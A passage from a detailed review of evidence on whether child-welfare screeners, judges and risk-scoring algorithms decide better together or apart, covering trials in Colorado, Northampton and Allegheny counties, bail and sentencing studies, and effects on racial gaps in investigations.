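H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases where the first reader and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements in which the second reader sides with whichever of them is right. For the knee scans, the three terms add up to 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116, or 87 percent, the same as in the simulation. The method would take about 132 readings for every 100 scans. It also needs competent readers. In the ECG study, the second reader was right little more than half the time, and the result was worse than the AI alone. In a real clinic, the second reader would know that every case they received was disputed, and might judge it differently.

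An agency may still have good reason to ask for the screener's judgement first, because that records what staff would have decided without the score. A county could also try the simulated method, in which software compares each screener's rating with a hidden score and cases where the two conflict go to a second screener.

### Giving reasons for the number

A screener who disagrees with a score shown without an explanation has little basis for examining the disagreement. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, observed this in a Colorado county that was about to introduce a model much like Allegheny's. (Vaithianathan, a co-author, helped build both models.) Teams of screeners reviewed old reports with scores attached. They tended to disregard a score that conflicted with their own view, and one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it.

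The researchers designed several displays to help, and the most successful listed the facts that had raised or lowered a child's score, with a bar for the size of each effect. In a model that adds up weighted facts, a fact's effect is roughly its weight multiplied by the difference between this child's value and the average. If the average child has four earlier reports and this one has two, the list will show "two earlier reports" as lowering the risk. This describes the calculation correctly, but a busy screener could easily misread it.

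In the formal test, 13 screeners worked through up to seven cases each and found the list helpful in 92 percent of their 73 case analyses. They found a display for testing "what if" questions helpful in only 16 percent. But some entries made little sense to them. One screener could not imagine why two parents' missing dates of birth were shown as a strong protective factor.

In Allegheny County, Kawakami and colleagues asked staff about ten possible changes to the tool. Six of the seven workers who saw it liked a prompt that would appear when their rating differed greatly from the score and would list facts they might have overlooked. Oh had found that the existing tool lacked this kind of fail-safe, one that also directs the screener to what needs checking. Six of eight liked a display that put the facts behind the score next to the kinds of facts the model could not use.

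All eight workers who considered the idea wanted to be able to remove people or old records from the calculation and see how the score changed. They complained that they had to include dead relatives and others with no part in the child's life. Adjusting the score this way would add some of the workers' own knowledge to it, but a worker could also keep removing people or records until the score matched their opinion. Workers saw this danger and suggested that supervisors see both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for each change.

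Opinion was more divided on showing the outcomes of similar past cases. Six of nine thought it would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Screeners in Colorado worried that such comparisons would encourage bias, and Zytek and colleagues left the similar cases out of their formal test.

Both studies recorded what staff thought of the designs. Neither measured whether the designs led to better decisions.

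### Anchoring, automation bias and misplaced trust

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to guess closer to it than they otherwise would, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. If these effects are strong, a screener who formally decides every case may add very little. Critics of laws requiring human oversight have the same worry.

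In the loan experiment, the faces were random before training and carried no useful information. Workers who saw them still gave weight to this advice, and did worse than workers who saw no face.

Those workers had no expertise in lending, and experienced staff seem to behave differently. When Zytek and colleagues gave the same cases to screeners and to 12 data and social scientists, the scientists reported relying heavily on the model in 46 percent of case analyses, compared with 16 percent for the screeners. One scientist, confused by a case description, decided to "completely defer to the model". Screeners may be more likely to ignore a good score than to follow a bad one. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so records of their decisions are a better test than their own accounts.

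A related objection is that explanations make people trust a model more without helping them spot its mistakes. Kawakami and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations led people to rely too much on a model, even when it made large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. Simple prompts to stop and reflect have shown more promise. In the Colorado study, the reason screeners gave most often for trusting a score was that it matched their intuition, which is no evidence that the score was right. Screeners also found the lists of facts helpful nearly every time, even though the facts were artificial, generated by software to resemble real records.

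Defenders of explanations can reply that a good one gives the screener something to check. If the list shows that four earlier reports raised the score, the screener can open them and find that they all came from the same feud. That is plausible, and a county could test it cheaply by planting some wrong scores in a set of training cases and counting how many staff catch with the list and without it.

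### Models that can read the case notes

The claim that screeners had more information than the model was easy to defend when models used only coded records, such as jail bookings and earlier reports, because only people could read the details in the written notes. Language models can now read those notes too.

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier technique on caseworkers' notes about 277 families in a Midwestern state. The technique sorted the words in the notes into 19 topics and used the mix of topics to predict whether children would return to their parents. The researchers compared these predictions with those from two standard risk questionnaires.

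More than 80 percent of cases ended in reunification, so a model could look accurate by almost always predicting it. The best model based on the questionnaires was right in 86 percent of cases but identified only 16.7 percent of the cases where children did not go home. The best model based on the notes identified 35.7 percent of these but was right in only 70 percent of cases overall, and combining the two sources did not help.

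This is weak evidence about what notes can add. The published rates imply that the first model found one such family out of six and the second found five out of 14. Counting topics also loses most of a note's content. It can pick up that a caseworker wrote about visits, but not that the mother missed the last three. The families in the study were already receiving services, and their caseworkers knew far more about them than a hotline screener does.

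Newer work uses language models, mostly to find facts. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) tested a model that read investigators' narratives and identified which drugs a family's case involved. The model was small enough to run on an agency's own computers. Experts reviewed 900 cases, and for several kinds of drug, 92 to 100 percent of the model's labels were right. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) used language models to go through long case files and pull out background that could help workers decide. The models did less well at tracking a family's progress toward the goals in its service plan, partly because the goals kept changing.

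These two studies test whether a model can find what is in a text, which is easier than predicting which children will come to harm. But they weaken the claim that only a person can use a narrative. If a county gave transcripts of its calls to a current language model, the screener would have little information about a call that the model lacked, apart from the caller's tone of voice. The screener would still choose what to ask next, which matters a great deal when a caller is vague or frightened. The screener would also still have to weigh a parent's privacy against a small chance of serious harm, a judgment that better reading does not settle.

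Giving the model access to case notes creates another problem for this arrangement because, as Moon and colleagues point out, the notes present the writer's perspective. If the model uses a screener's write-up, a high score may only reflect the worry that the screener has just typed in. In the framework of Amin and colleagues, this kind of overlap between the score and the screener's own judgment can make advice worse than no advice.

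A county could keep the person in charge and still benefit from the language model by having it read the old files and list what is in them, without rating the risk. A screener with a few minutes per report could then learn that three earlier investigations mentioned opioids, and decide what that means for the current report. The county would need to check how much the list leaves out as well as whether its entries are correct, because a screener who has the list may never open the files.

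## Does a human with the last word improve on the score?

When a county has staff decide every case with a risk score in view, their decisions should be able to improve on those the same staff would make without the score and on those based on the score alone. Researchers can test the first comparison in a trial that hides the score for some families. The second is harder to test because the law seldom lets software alone decide whether to investigate a family, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if it had.

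### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on both. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The tool came from Vaithianathan's research centre and produces the same kind of 1-to-20 score as Allegheny's. Grimon and Mills did not build it, but their study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

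In this county, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. For each report, someone read out the caller's account, and others looked up the family's history. Then one of them, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It displayed a score for roughly half the households and none for the rest, and each household kept its assignment in any later report. The team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

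The researchers measured harm by linking the children to statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, such as those for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that ordinary care would have prevented, and combined them into an index with equal weights.

Access to the score lowered injury admissions by 0.034 per child, or 21 percent, from an average of 0.166 in the control group. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The combined index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six kinds of visit became less frequent, though none of the changes was significant at the 5 percent level by itself.

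Most strikingly, about 1.5 percent of the control group were in the top 1 percent of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6 percent of the group with the score (p = 0.004), or roughly 20 fewer children. At $62,500 in public costs per maltreated child, preventing 20 cases would save $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. But Grimon and Mills had not planned this test in advance, and some of those children may have been maltreated before the trial.

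They had not specified in advance how to combine the six kinds of visit either, and the main result depends on that choice. Counting each hospital visit only once, even if it fits several categories, gives p = 0.100. However, one check supports the result. The tool failed to display a score for 11 percent of the children assigned to have one, and those children did no better than the control group. Overall, there is fair evidence that the score reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

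The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to support strong conclusions about removals. It had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in them.

### Different children, same number of investigations

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children with or without the score. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score, and the screen-in rate was nearly the same across the whole scale in both groups. Some low-scoring reports contain allegations that the law requires the county to investigate, and some high-scoring ones describe nothing that legally counts as maltreatment. Many high-scoring families also had an open case, and the county had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

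Seeing the score changed which children the teams screened in at a given score. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, and nobody investigated the children whom the teams screened out. If those children later came to less harm in one group, that group's teams must have been better at identifying families they could safely leave alone. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Among screened-in children, investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of cases with the score and 6 percent without it.

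The teams' notes offer a clue to how this happened. When teams had the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 percentage points higher than the base of 59 percent, and the share that used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", was 4.3 points higher than the base of 65 percent. The benefit came almost entirely from difficult reports. Where teams expressed no uncertainty in their notes, the score made no difference to harm.

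Grimon and Mills explain the improvement with a model in which staff see a child's true risk r through an error ε, so that their impression is m = r + ε. A sensible screener pulls this impression towards the average risk, α, and more strongly when the errors are large:

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = V(r) ÷ (V(r) + V(ε))

The variance, or spread, of the screener's remaining mistakes is V(r)V(ε) ÷ (V(r) + V(ε)), where V(r) is the variance of true risk and V(ε) is the variance of staff errors. If both are 1, the result is 0.5. If the score saves staff from misreading a long file and halves V(ε), the result falls to 0.33. In a group where V(r) is 2, it falls by more, from 0.67 to 0.40. This matches the trial's pattern of larger estimated gains for disadvantaged groups, although the differences between groups were not significant.

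The model assumes that the score reduces error, so it can't show that the score did. It also doesn't explain why staff didn't investigate more of the children with troubling histories, as one would expect if they had simply come to understand family histories better. They may have used the history to ask whether things had recently got worse, or whether another visit would help. The score may also have worked partly by reminding staff to think about the past, whatever the number was. The trial can't fully separate these explanations, because it had no group that received a reminder without a number.

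### Estimating what the score would do alone

The trial had no group in which the score decided. Grimon and Mills estimated the result of such an arrangement from the control group, where staff had decided without the tool:

1. They ranked the control children by their hidden scores.
2. They marked the top 30 percent as children the algorithm would investigate, to match the real rate.
3. If the staff and the algorithm agreed about a child, they used the child's actual hospital record.
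4. If staff had investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, and again used the actual record.
5. If staff had closed the report and the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's harm index. They never let the index fall below that of a child with no relevant visits.

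The last step is max(y − R, H), where y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit and H is the lowest possible value. The researchers repeated the calculation for many values of R.

A rough count shows that the outcome depends on the assumptions for about 42 of every 100 children. Screening rates hardly varied with the score, so if staff and the algorithm each picked 30 children, about nine (30 percent of 30) would be on both lists. Each would pick 21 whom the other left out, and neither would pick the remaining 49. The records determine the outcome only for the 58 children on whom staff and the algorithm agree.

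Step 4 treats the investigations that would be lost as useless, which favours the algorithm unless some investigations do harm, for example by frightening a family away from doctors. Step 5 has a more serious weakness. It assumes the same benefit for every child, subject to the lower limit, but the case for human judgement is partly that staff can tell which children an investigation would help.

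Even with these generous assumptions, staff who saw the score did better than the algorithm for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well for larger ones. One standard deviation is very large, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. But the difference between staff with the score and the algorithm alone was not statistically significant. The paper's estimates on harm give no sign that this algorithm would have done better alone, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that people and algorithms together would outperform automation.

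The exercise also tests just one algorithm, which ranks children by their chance of removal and uses no information about the current call. A model trained on hospital injuries, or on which families benefit from a visit, might do better. Grimon and Mills also tested a rule with perfect foresight, which investigates the 30 percent of children who will come to the most harm. It beat staff who had the score if an investigation lowers harm by more than half a standard deviation.

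They also asked whether the county should have required an investigation at the highest scores, as Allegheny's default does unless a supervisor objects. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom staff screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A default might have protected some of them. When staff could see the score, the index for such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). Voluntary use of the score had therefore already achieved most of what a default could, at least among this small number of children.

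### Race in the Colorado trial

Teams without the score investigated about 30 percent of children who were not Black. They investigated Black children with similar scores 19 percentage points more often. The gap was widest among children in the lower half of predicted risk, where Grimon and Mills report 60 points in their text but 43 in the regression behind their main result. In that regression, access to the score reduced the gap by 40 points, nearly closing it. Across all scores, the gap fell from 20 points to seven, but that change was not statistically significant.

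These changes are large, but the group is very small. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the subgroups compared had as few as 23. In the researchers' preregistered test, which uses the full 1-to-20 scale, the reduction is smaller and not significant. The same is true when they add race as hospitals recorded it. Every version shows a reduction, so the result is promising, but a county with a larger Black population would have to test it again.

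The estimated gap in harm between Black and other children fell by 62 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). An earlier draft reported a highly statistically significant combined change in the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. That result came from an error in how the researchers had used their statistical software, and the corrected figures show no significant change. The researchers also did not detect more harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams now investigated less often.

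If an algorithm had decided alone, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when staff decided without it. This estimate is more reliable than the one for harm because it depends only on which children have the highest scores, not on assumptions about what an investigation achieves.

### Why Northampton's staff acted on high scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the other large trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

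In Colorado, high-scoring children were investigated no more often, and hospital visits fell. In Northampton, they got more services and placements, and repeat reports fell. Part of the contrast may come from what each trial could measure. The Colorado trial was too small to detect a moderate rise in removals. It also looked at repeat reports and found at most a 5 percent drop, which could be due to chance.

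The decision was also different. The Colorado teams heard the caller's account first and then discussed the score as a group. In Northampton the score went to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* (LehighValleyNews.com) describes an early trial run there, which may not match the arrangement in the randomised study. In that trial run, frontline screeners did not see the score. A supervisor had to approve any report a screener wanted to close, and ran the file through the tool first. If the score was from 1 to 8, the supervisor could approve the closure without reading the report.

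A score used in this way works as a check on closed reports, much like the fail-safe that Oh describes. Supervisors use it to decide which files to read again, and one would expect the extra attention to go to the highest scores. In the Colorado meetings, everyone was already paying attention to the family, so a high score could draw less extra attention. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two counties also differ in their laws, caseloads and families.

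It is harder to tell whether decisions in Northampton became more accurate. The model there predicts placement outside the home, so placing more high-scoring children brings decisions into line with the score whether or not the score is right. The fall in later reports is better evidence, but some of the fall may result from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. Hospital records would help to settle this.

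### A third county, where the effects faded

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies another large county in the western United States, which introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers used this difference to compare decisions in about 130,000 records, each covering one child on one report. With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They did not treat higher-risk reports differently, and the effects shrank over time.

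The comparison is shaky. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. That gap may have existed before, but the county's older records don't show which meetings were in the morning. The results for repeat reports also conflict. They were 3 percentage points lower when staff used the tool in one table, but 5 points higher in another table based on a smaller sample.

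These small effects are consistent with the Colorado trial, where the score also barely changed screening rates. Grimon and Mills found the improvement only by looking at children's later hospital records. Haim and Vaithianathan had no hospital records, so they could have missed a similar improvement.

Tools that agencies use after screening have a weaker record of reducing harm. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data on more than a million maltreatment investigations and, according to Haim and Vaithianathan, found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments.

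### When Allegheny's tool displayed wrong scores

To improve on the score, people should be able to notice when it is wrong. Allegheny County tested this by accident. For a time after the launch in 2016, the software's live queries to the county's databases sometimes returned zeros in place of real values, and the model calculated scores from them. A parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Other mismatches had more ordinary causes, such as the county later identifying a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

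De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with those shown on screen. Most of the displayed scores were the same as the recalculated ones or close to them. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those on families already under investigation.

Staff responded to the tool. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, but the rate for reports that belonged in the "mandatory" group rose from 58 to 71 percent. They did not follow it blindly, since they screened in 66 percent of the reports labelled mandatory on screen, and 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the glitch.

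Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They were as likely to investigate a report that belonged in the mandatory group even when its displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the mandatory label appeared correctly.

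The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. The county opened a case after more than half of the investigated reports with an underestimated score in that range, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, though they could see the same family records as the screeners.

The results for false alarms are less reassuring, because staff still investigated more than half of the families the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. They might have investigated many of them anyway, since a family with a true score of 17 is not low-risk. Nobody can say how many needless visits the glitch caused without knowing what staff would have done if no label had appeared. Closing these reports also required a supervisor's approval, which would discourage even a screener who had noticed the mistake from overriding the label.

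Staff were also well placed to catch the glitch, because the correct history was still in the database and screeners had learned to read it before the tool existed. A model that has the right facts but gives them the wrong weights is much harder to correct, because nothing in the file looks out of place. New staff who have always worked with a score may also be worse at catching errors. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the model would have given with the right data, which may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

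De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study from Maryland in which clerical errors led to incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. This may be because people find it easiest to correct the errors that worry them most.

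### Judges who override the score

Courts that gave judges a risk score have seen much smaller gains than Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation suggested. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study that found no effect on incarceration and another that found it fell much less than reformers had hoped. They attribute these results largely to how differently judges respond to the recommendations.

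In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

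One reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges tended to be lenient with young defendants because courts have long regarded them as less blameworthy. These decisions were mistakes if risk is all that matters, but they were correct by the judges' standard, since a sentence is supposed to reflect guilt as well as risk. A study that counts only reoffending will therefore make judges look worse at predicting than they are.

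In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions, where the judge's task is closer to pure prediction. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic details.

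A court could in theory let only the good judges override the score. But it would need years of decisions to identify them, and overriding well at bail hearings might not carry over to other work.

### Comparing a judge, a judge with a score, and a score

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a pretrial risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others then developed a way to use such a trial to compare all three arrangements.

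The obstacle is again selective labels, but random assignment avoids much of the problem. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 randomly assigned defendants without the score and releases 700, of whom 100 commit a new offence. The judge sees another 1,000 with the score and again releases 700, of whom 90 commit a new offence. The score has prevented ten harmful releases.

The score has also prevented ten needless detentions, though nobody can observe these directly. Because of random assignment, both groups contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well, W. The judge wrongly held W − 600 of them without the score and W − 610 with it, so the difference is ten whatever the value of W.

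This method doesn't fully work for the score alone. If the score would release 50 people whom the judge held, anywhere from none to all 50 might have offended if released. The researchers can only calculate a best and a worst case, much as Grimon and Mills did with their assumed benefits.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to Dane County and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the recommendations, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. These results conflict less than they appear to with those of Angelova and colleagues, because the trial covered only one judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

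### What the successes have in common

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI was better.

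It is therefore easier for staff with a score to outperform staff without one than to outperform the score alone. The Colorado and Northampton trials both suggest that staff with a score can do better than staff without one. The evidence that staff improve on the score itself is weaker. It consists of a statistically uncertain estimate from Colorado, a glitch that staff partly corrected, and a minority of bail judges who did better than the score.

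The best-supported explanation for the successes is that the humans had information the model lacked. The Colorado model did not use the current allegation, so the teams always had information to add. Allegheny's screeners could see facts that the faulty queries had missed, and the better bail judges seemed to use information that the algorithm did not have. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies might withhold some information from the model so that staff retain an advantage, which agrees with Amin and colleagues' analysis of overlapping information. But withholding information makes sense only if staff and the restricted model together do better than a model with more information would do alone, and no trial has compared the two.

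Knowing what goes into the score should help people use their own information without counting anything twice. The Colorado workers trained on examples such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a case the law required them to investigate whatever the score. When the trial ended, supervisors still remembered that the score only summarised the past. Every team had this training, so the trial can't show how much it mattered.

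Group discussion is another possible explanation, because a worker who wants to dismiss a score has to persuade four colleagues, while a judge can do it alone. Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams and could not distinguish their effects on harm, though larger teams did more to narrow the gaps between groups on some measures. The county had not assigned team sizes at random. Discussion is clearly not enough to change decisions much, since the teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also met in groups and used a model without the current allegation, and their decisions changed little.

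A shared aim may matter as much as any of these. In Virginia, judges disagreed with the score about young defendants because their aim differed from the one the score was built for, and better information would not have resolved the disagreement. Hotlines have the same problem to some degree, since screeners consider a shorter period than the model's predictions cover. Before calling an override a mistake, an agency should ask whether the person was trying to predict the same outcome as the model.

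### A trial that would settle it

The missing comparison is between staff who see the score and a rule that follows it. If the true difference in harm were 0.03 standard deviations, a simple trial would need about 25,000 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, judging by the precision of the Colorado results. That is more than five times as many children as the Colorado trial had.

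A county could test this with fewer children by randomizing only the cases where staff and the rule disagree, because when they agree, the child's outcome is the same under both. Staff would see the score and choose an action as usual. If the rule gave a different action, the county would pick one of the two at random and carry it out. In Colorado, staff and the rule would disagree on about 42 of every 100 children, so an average difference of 0.03 across all children would be about 0.07 among those 42. Detecting that difference would take about 4,500 disagreements, which means screening about 11,000 children.

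Such a trial would have to exclude every report that the law requires the county to investigate, and any child staff believed to be in immediate danger. Staff may also put less effort into the file if a coin toss can overrule them, as workers do in Athey and colleagues' model when the machine has the final choice.

A one-sided version would be easier to defend. The county would still investigate every family that staff chose to investigate, and would also investigate a random selection of the high-scoring families whose reports staff had closed. This would show whether staff are right to leave high-scoring families alone, though not whether they are right to investigate low-scoring ones. Researchers would have to judge the result by the children's later injuries rather than by removals, because a child can hardly be removed without an investigation.

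## Does human discretion narrow or widen racial gaps?

Staff may make better decisions than a score alone would for children overall, but still treat Black and white families differently. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners also investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children. Two studies of the tool appear to conflict on whether the staff or the score has narrowed that gap.

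Both measure the gap mainly as the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points. The size of the gap, even if it is zero, doesn't prove whether screening is fair, because one group may face more risk than the other.

### The score alone and staff with the score

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the county's screening decisions with the results of following the score alone. It covers reports from August 2016 to May 2018 on which staff had a choice. Investigating every report that scored 15 or more and closing the rest would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff who had the score screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

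In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that the data had errors in how it identified children, and recommended a different way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis on new files in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children screened in (corrected data) | White children screened in (corrected data) | Gap (corrected data) | Gap (original data) |
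|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |

The main result held in the corrected data, but the small improvement since the tool's arrival almost disappeared. The comparison of accuracy between the score and staff also reversed. The researchers had counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to close as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the original data showed the score alone was right for 51 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. The corrected figures were 48.4 percent for the score and 50.4 percent for staff, and the researchers no longer say which was more accurate.

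They did not build the tool. They worked with the county to get data and access to its staff, but did the analysis and writing independently.

### How staff departed from the score

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the score was too high for families with a lot of public-agency contact and too low for families with little. A parent who sees a private therapist, for example, leaves no county record. Black families have more of this contact on average, so staff who give that contact less weight will narrow the gap even if they never think about race. In one case the score was 20, and the family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and there was little point in investigating the home.

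Five screeners said they deliberately took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One was handling a report about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. The boy's dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in but had never reported him, which the screener attributed to the boy being white. Other staff said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the narrower racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

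These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the decisions in the data and after the county had changed the model. Staff also have a legal reason to say they ignore race.

The original paper's figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of the narrowing, which is that staff followed the score loosely. They screened in about 69 percent of Black children and 65 percent of white children with scores of 15 or more, and about 45 and 40 percent of those with lower scores. Staff therefore investigated Black children slightly more often on both sides of the threshold, but a score of 15 or more raised the chance of an investigation by only about 25 percentage points. Under the machine-only rule, the chance would have risen from zero to 100 percent. If staff had treated the two groups alike on each side of the threshold, the 20-point gap in the score's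 recommendations would have become a gap of about 5 points (20 × 0.25). The actual gap was 9 points.

People who often depart from a score with a large racial gap will therefore tend to shrink the gap, even if they depart at random. The remaining 4 points don't show that staff were biased, because Black children in the high-scoring group were also more likely to have the highest scores.

### Objections to the machine-only benchmark

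Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, made a similar objection in the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). This is a good reason not to present the 20-point gap as something the county did, but an agency considering automating its hotline needs this kind of estimate.

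The choice of threshold is a bigger problem. A threshold of 15 produces the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose it because the software labelled scores from 15 up as high risk, and because the rule would have screened in about as many children as staff did. The corrected data undermine the second reason, since the rule would have screened in about 59 percent of Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47 percent.

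A rule that matched the staff's rate would need a higher threshold. The stricter "mandatory" label applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children in the corrected data, a gap of 11.7 points. A fairer estimate for the score alone is therefore probably between 12 and 18 points, still well above the 7 points for staff with the score. In the original data, the score alone produced a wider gap than staff with the score at every threshold the researchers tried.

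They also tested only the first version of the tool. The current version might have a smaller gap on its own because it no longer uses the repeat-report model, which over-represented Black children.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. They used 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 and calculated

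change in gap = (Black rate after − white rate after) − (Black rate before − white rate before)

Subtracting one gap from the other removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in investigations. The gap was 10.9 points before the tool and fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among reports with similar allegations, callers, children and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

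The gap shrank most among reports scoring 18 to 20, falling by 6.0 points from 9.2. The county restricted discretion most for these reports, since the software defaults most of them to an investigation. (In the Colorado trial, where the score came without a default, Grimon and Mills found the clearest narrowing among low-scoring children.) The gap across all reports widened again in later years, but the improvement at the top of the scale lasted. Individual screeners' gaps also became more alike, and fewer screeners had very large ones.

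The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. For this outcome, the researchers could use abuse reports as a control group, because the county investigates all of them regardless of score. If some other policy had made removals more equal, the gap should have narrowed for abuse reports too. Investigators never see the score, so any effect must have come from a change in which families they visited.

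That change may have come partly from investigating more white families. The share of reports about white children that were closed but followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent. For Black children, it fell from 3.02 to 2.70 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret the larger proportional fall for white children as a sign that the tool helped screeners identify high-risk white families they had been missing. Investigating those families might help their children, but it would not reduce unnecessary investigations of Black families.

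The whole county adopted the tool at once, so the estimates assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. They also vary with the data and the period:

- The corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues show a fall of only 0.7 points. They counted children rather than reports and had only 19 months of data from before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the gap was unusually small just before the launch, which matters more in a short baseline.
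- In 2022 the Associated Press reported that an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers had found no statistically significant effect on the screening gap. (The county's web page on the tool links to replies from the county and the Carnegie Mellon researchers about inaccuracies in the article.)
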